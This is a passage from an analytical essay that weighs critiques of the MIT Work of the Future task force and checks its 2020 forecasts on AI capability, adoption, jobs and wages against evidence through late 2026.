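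The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to organized labor, would go further. EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, by Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, criticizes Autor by name but never mentions the task force. It is still relevant to claim 3 because Autor and colleagues thought technology was probably part of the reason pay fell behind, while Bivens and Mishel saw no reason to consider automation a significant factor since the mid-1990s.

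Bivens and Mishel's best evidence concerns timing. If technology were raising demand for educated workers, the extra pay from a college degree should have kept growing. It grew by about 1 percentage point a year from 1979 to 2000 but by only 0.13 points a year from 2000 to 2019. Meanwhile, the gap between high earners and the median worker widened faster than before. They also found no job polarization between 1999 and 2007, and cited a 2015 paper in which Autor acknowledged that the pattern had changed. The task force's figures for middle-skill jobs compare only 1970 with 2016, so they don't show when the decline took place.

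Growth in capital investment also fell, from 5.1% a year in 1995–2002 to 1.7% in 2007–2016, and growth in software investment fell from about 16% to 4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a surge of automation in those years. EPI also pointed to slow productivity growth, but this is weaker evidence because so-so technology would hardly affect productivity.

Autor gave technology more weight than EPI did, but they disagree less than their exchanges suggest. At the webinar he named technology, trade and institutions as causes of stagnant pay, and said institutions were at least as important as the other two in explaining why countries differed. In a later report on AI, EPI argued that how an economist explains stagnant pay depends on which model of the labor market they start from. In a competitive market, supply and demand set wages, so a big change in pay must come from a change in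 supply or demand, and technology is an obvious possible cause. If employers have power over pay, unions and minimum wages can change it even when technology stays the same.

In the late 1990s, the internet was spreading quickly, yet most workers' wages grew well, which EPI credited to very low unemployment. It therefore wanted governments to keep unemployment low as well as strengthen unions and the minimum wage, and expected little from labor policies specific to AI. The task force's main proposals also address bargaining and minimum wages but don't include a plan for full employment. Furman (2024) also doubted that labor policy should try to steer technology. He thought it should "mostly take technology as given" and help people adapt, which would leave out the part of claim 4 about directing innovation. EPI's AI report and Furman's essay make general arguments, and neither is a review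 of the task force's work.

### Were the proposals too cautious?

Few published critics criticized the task force by name for proposing too little. Atkinson and the Independent Review's reviewer thought it proposed too much, or the wrong things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' reviewer, a labor economist, found the tax proposal "particularly interesting" and did not call for anything bolder.

The economist Anton Korinek, who hosted the webinar, worried that the final report could create a false sense of security if machines eventually did nearly everything better than people. Marinescu supported the task force's ideas on wages and bargaining but wanted to consider a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, in case some people's labor lost its value. She noted that American benefits often depend on having a job, so people without one could be left without support.

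Autor didn't like the idea of a basic income, calling it "the answer at the moment to a problem we don't have." He doubted that Americans would pay for people who weren't working, and thought that work gives people identity, structure and social esteem that a check can't provide. Marinescu replied that better jobs and a basic income were compatible, and that a payment to everyone might be more popular than aid for a few.

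Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI, the other discussant, praised the report warmly but pointed out a limit of collective bargaining. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE had won a contract requiring Marriott to give 165 days' notice before introducing automation and to offer retraining. But no such contract could protect hotel workers from Airbnb, which took business from their employer without employing them. The final report calls for new forms of worker representation, which might address this problem, and Autor agreed that the details were hard to work out.

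## How its AI forecasts have held up since ChatGPT

In January 2021, 22 months before ChatGPT came out, Anton Korinek warned that the final report could create a false sense of security. The machines he was worried about did not exist yet. To judge whether the task force underestimated AI, we have to separate what AI can do, how fast firms adopt it and what happens to jobs, because a forecaster can be wrong about one and right about the others. Autor and colleagues made a similar distinction about warehouse robots. They cited an estimate that it would take three to five years to develop robot arms that could threaten picking and packing jobs, and added that this left out the time warehouses would need to install them.

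The task force's most detailed account of AI's abilities came in a December 2020 research brief by Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Together with the final report and Elisabeth Reynolds's remarks at its launch, it contains forecasts with very different horizons:

| Subject | Forecast from late 2020 | Horizon | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
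| Reasoning | People are better at "non-routine reasoning" | "The foreseeable future" | AI has solved open mathematical problems and equals professionals on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects |
| Human-level AI | "Probably still many decades in the future" | After about 2040 | Not reached |
| Spread of AI and automation | Start of a "30- to 40-year cycle" | 2050 to 2060 | Over 70% of surveyed businesses used generative AI regularly by July 2024 |
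| Driverless vehicles | "Limited use by 2030" | 2030 | Paid robotaxi rides in several cities by 2025 |
| Jobs | More openings than workers for two decades | 2040 | 7.7 million American openings in October |

### What AI can do

Malone and colleagues wrote that AI was "nowhere close" to people in the breadth and depth of its perception, reasoning, communication and creativity. They expected machines to take over tasks that had a real pattern and plenty of examples to learn it from, such as judging credit risks. They thought people would keep the advantage in work that needed social skills, common sense, physical skill in unpredictable places (such as plumbing under a kitchen sink) or the general intelligence to handle a new situation.

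Open mathematical problems are a hard test of non-routine reasoning, because nobody has a solution to copy. One concerned the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. For decades the best known method took about n log n steps for n data points. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that about n times the square root of log n steps are enough and that no method can do better, at least in the standard model of such calculations. Andreas Maier noted in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) that the result has a machine-checked proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month, after more than 160 years of attempts.

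The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. People still did better on most of the projects, but the advantage that the brief predicted would last for the foreseeable future had become much smaller.

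Neither result provides much evidence about plumbing or nursing. In the final report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the work of a home health aide as a better test of general intelligence than conversation, since an aide has to lift a frail person, notice changes in behavior and talk to the family. Remote freelance projects don't test most of these abilities. The brief's forecast about physical work may still be right, even though its forecast about reasoning has held up poorly.

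Malone and colleagues had two main reasons for predicting that human-level AI was many decades away. One was that many AI systems in 2020 needed huge sets of hand-labeled examples and failed after tiny changes to their inputs. The other was that, for 60 years, forecasters had on average put human-level AI about 20 years in the future. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far off.

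They were more careful than this suggests. They mentioned GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as a recent step toward general AI, rejected the idea that computers would never be creative, and said it was very hard to predict what machines would be able to do. Autor and colleagues left out most of this caution in the final report, where they described general AI as something "experts agree is far in the future." Nobody has built human-level AI yet, so the forecast that it is many decades away could still prove correct. But much of the technical case for that forecast no longer holds, and the charge of underestimating AI's capabilities is fair.

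### How fast it spreads

Reynolds's "30- to 40-year cycle," which Axios reported, matches the report's statement that major technologies often take four decades from invention to full adoption. Nobody can check this forecast until the 2050s, but early adoption of generative AI looks unusually fast.

In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, written for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) argued in detail that economists underrate AI. His argument is about economists in general, not the task force. He noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of businesses that regularly used generative AI in at least one function rose from 33% in 2023 to over 70% in July 2024.

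Robusto also estimated how long several technologies took to go from their main breakthrough to widespread adoption. Steam engines took about 70 years, electricity 30 and the internet 12. Generative AI took about five, counting from the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. He acknowledged that the start and end points are open to dispute.

The internet's history is the best reason to be careful with these numbers, because it shows that a technology can reach most firms quickly and take decades to change how they operate. By Robusto's count, the internet was in widespread use by about 1995. Yet when the task force visited firms a quarter of a century later, the internet and other old digital technologies were still changing work more than AI was. The McKinsey surveys also count a company that uses AI regularly in only one department, so they are weak evidence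 of how much work AI does there. Another reason generative AI spread quickly is that people could use it on computers and phones they already owned. Warehouse robots don't have this advantage, because firms have to buy them.

The task force's most specific forecast about diffusion was for driverless vehicles. Autor and colleagues expected the shift to take more than a decade and to start with systems confined to particular areas. They expected "limited use by 2030" in trucking, which they considered one of the easier cases, and probably no faster adoption of driverless passenger cars. David Mindell told Axios at the time that people had been promised driverless cars by 2018 and still didn't have them.

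By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling rides in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while driverless trucks were only beginning commercial trips. The task force had predicted that early services would work in certain cities, but it seems to have been wrong about the order, since cars got ahead of trucks. The forecast mattered because the United States had more than three million commercial drivers, and the task force hoped that a slow change would let older drivers retire while younger ones trained for new roles.

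Mindell was still making the case for slow adoption in 2026. MIT SHASS's *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, an account of an MIT forum that May, does not mention the task force but includes his example of cargo flights so long that they need six pilots. "We don't know how to take that six number down to five yet," he said, even though plenty of money is behind the attempt. Aviation has a system of safety rules and procedures that took decades to build, and a more capable autopilot doesn't replace it. This is a strong reply to Robusto for work where mistakes kill people, but a weaker one for marketing copy or customer service, where a firm can try a chatbot next week and drop it if it fails.

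### What has happened to jobs

Robusto's most original point bears on the task force's claim that technology creates new work as it replaces old work. It concerns what he called plasticity, or how easily a technology adapts to new tasks after its introduction. Railroads and electricity created occupations that lasted for decades, but he argued that AI might learn to do the jobs it creates. McKinsey had predicted in 2023 that automation could take over tasks filling about 30% of American working hours by 2030, with new kinds of work likely to offset the losses. That offset would be smaller if AI could also do much of the new work.

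The historical record can't settle this. The task force found that 63% of jobs were in titles added since 1940, which shows that new work kept appearing for almost 80 years, but for nearly all of that time machines were much less adaptable than AI is now. Robusto proposed a mechanism but gave no evidence that it was already operating. The policies he considered most practical, such as better unemployment insurance and retraining, resemble the task force's, although he thought they would be too small if AI developers turned out to be right.

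The task force forecast that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers to fill them for two decades. *Innovation, Economic Security, and the Future of Work*, an essay by Autor, Mindell and Reynolds drawn from the same work, dropped the words "we anticipate" and stated that this would happen. The forecast can't be settled before 2040, and so far the American figures are mixed. Employers had 7.739 million openings in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). But they hired 5.365 million people, 104,000 fewer than in September.

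Openings made up 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs, up from a low of 4% in December 2025 but well below the peak of 7.5% in March 2022. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that finance and professional services led the October rise. AI can do many of the tasks in those fields, so the rise is some evidence against the expectation that demand for office workers would have collapsed by now. It doesn't prove a labor shortage either, because the forecast concerns openings relative to available workers, and a firm can advertise a job for months without filling it.

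The clearest sign of trouble concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the task force's brief on the productivity J-curve, has tracked employment since ChatGPT's release using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for roughly one in six American workers. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found no widespread job losses from AI, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap was 13% a year earlier, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*.

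The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Some of it could come from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics cited overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributed it to a job market in which firms did little hiring or firing. When hiring slows for any reason, people without jobs suffer most, and many of them are young, which could explain why older workers in the same occupations did better.

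Interest rates and overhiring don't explain as well why young people in AI-exposed occupations did worse than other young people, unless they hit those occupations especially hard, as they may well have in software. But both effects should fade as the pandemic recedes, and the gap has grown. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." AI is probably part of the cause, but the payroll figures don't show how large a part.

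The task force had seen this mechanism on a small scale. A senior leader at a large healthcare system told the researchers that automation had not fully replaced a single worker. It had mainly eliminated open positions, which Autor and colleagues recognized would reduce employment in those roles over time. They wrote that layoffs and hiring slowdowns affect workers very differently, but they didn't explore what a slowdown would do to people who had not yet been hired. If AI explains most of the Stanford findings, the task force was right that mass layoffs were not coming soon but missed the harm to job seekers.

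In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This fits the task force's warning that new technology would make gains more unequal if American institutions did not change.

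AI or weak institutions may not have caused the fall in employees' share of total income. That total also includes profits, rents, the income of the self-employed and the wear on equipment, and any of these can lower employees' share by growing faster than pay. For example, data centers full of computer chips that soon need replacing would lower it even if nobody lost a job to AI. Workers can also be better off while their share falls, as when total income grows by 5% and pay by 3%. *Resolving the Automation Paradox*, a January 2026 paper by Autor and B. N. Kausik listed in MIT Economics' *AI and the Future of Work*, a list of Autor's research, addresses this combination.

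### How the task force's members changed their views

Autor had become less certain before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), he wrote that economists were entering an era of AI uncertainty. AI can learn tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, so economists can no longer assume that such tasks can't be automated. This undermines part of the reasoning behind the task force's account of polarization, at least when that account is used to predict future changes.

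In 2024 the reviewer for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review still found the book "reassuring" amid alarming headlines. The reviewer noted that most of the AI in use when the book appeared could solve only narrow problems, and expected the technology chapters to become outdated quickly. But the review offered no new evidence on jobs, and it went too far in writing that the authors' research did not support the idea that automation displaces workers, since they had said repeatedly that it displaces some.

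In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor took a more hopeful view, arguing that AI could help people with less training do work now reserved for a small number of highly paid experts. His example was nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a medical degree. With good software, he suggested, more workers might do something similar in law, medicine or engineering. He presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction.

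He has since tested a related idea in an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. The researchers randomly gave two-thirds of the lawyers an AI drafting assistant. After 90 days, graders who didn't know which lawyers had the tool scored those lawyers' drafts 0.38 standard deviations higher than the others'. For typical scores, that would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. When the researchers took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgment, only those with seven or more years in practice had improved on average.

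Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." The result supports his hope that AI can raise the quality of people's work and weakens the hope that they will learn from using it. The study covered three months in one profession, and even the junior participants were qualified lawyers, so it doesn't test whether a paralegal could do a lawyer's job with AI. Google paid for the study and employed Autor's six co-authors.

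The need for junior staff to learn on the job is a problem for the argument that change will be gradual. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said he would reluctantly choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. He defended the remark in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) and warned against "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs." Junior staff learn to be senior economists partly by doing the work that AI can now do. If firms stop hiring them, the shortage of experienced people will appear years later, when it is hard to fix.

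Autor's view on the total number of jobs has changed little since the final report. He told Lichtenberg that the danger was losing some specialties while new ones appeared, rather than a large net loss of jobs, because the people who lose the old careers generally don't get the new ones. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal panel excerpted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, he said he didn't expect a world in which human judgment and know-how had "no economic value." Mindell said at the MIT forum that "what matters is the new work," which is close to what he and Autor wrote in 2020.

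Autor's explanation of who gains from automation has become more precise. At the forum he said the outcome depends on whether automation removes a job's routine tasks or its expert ones. A translator has more time to translate if software formats the documents, but if software does the translating, the translator's skill becomes less scarce and pay is likely to fall even if the job survives.

His policy ideas have changed more. At the forum he recommended broader ownership of capital and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. Neither was among the main proposals of 2020. Wider ownership would give people income that doesn't depend on the value of their labor, which is closer to the basic income he argued against in 2021.

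Autor has also questioned the advice to build technology that helps workers. Schmidt Sciences' *David Autor*, a summary of his 2024 fellowship project, describes the usual appeals for "labor-augmenting technologies" as "non-actionable" because the term has no formal meaning in current research on automation. The task force had made such an appeal when it asked the government to fund human-centered AI. In his project, Autor aims to define the term by working out how new tools interact with expertise.

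MIT has continued the work through other groups, including the Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Autor co-directs, and a working group on generative AI. In 2025 the economics department announced a research center on inequality and the future of work, led by Daron Acemoglu with Autor and Simon Johnson as co-directors. The three presented a plan for "pro-worker AI" at an online event in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026) summarized their message as a warning that disruption was coming and that the United States was not on a path to prevent the worst of it. In 2020 the task force had described slow adoption as a chance to prepare.
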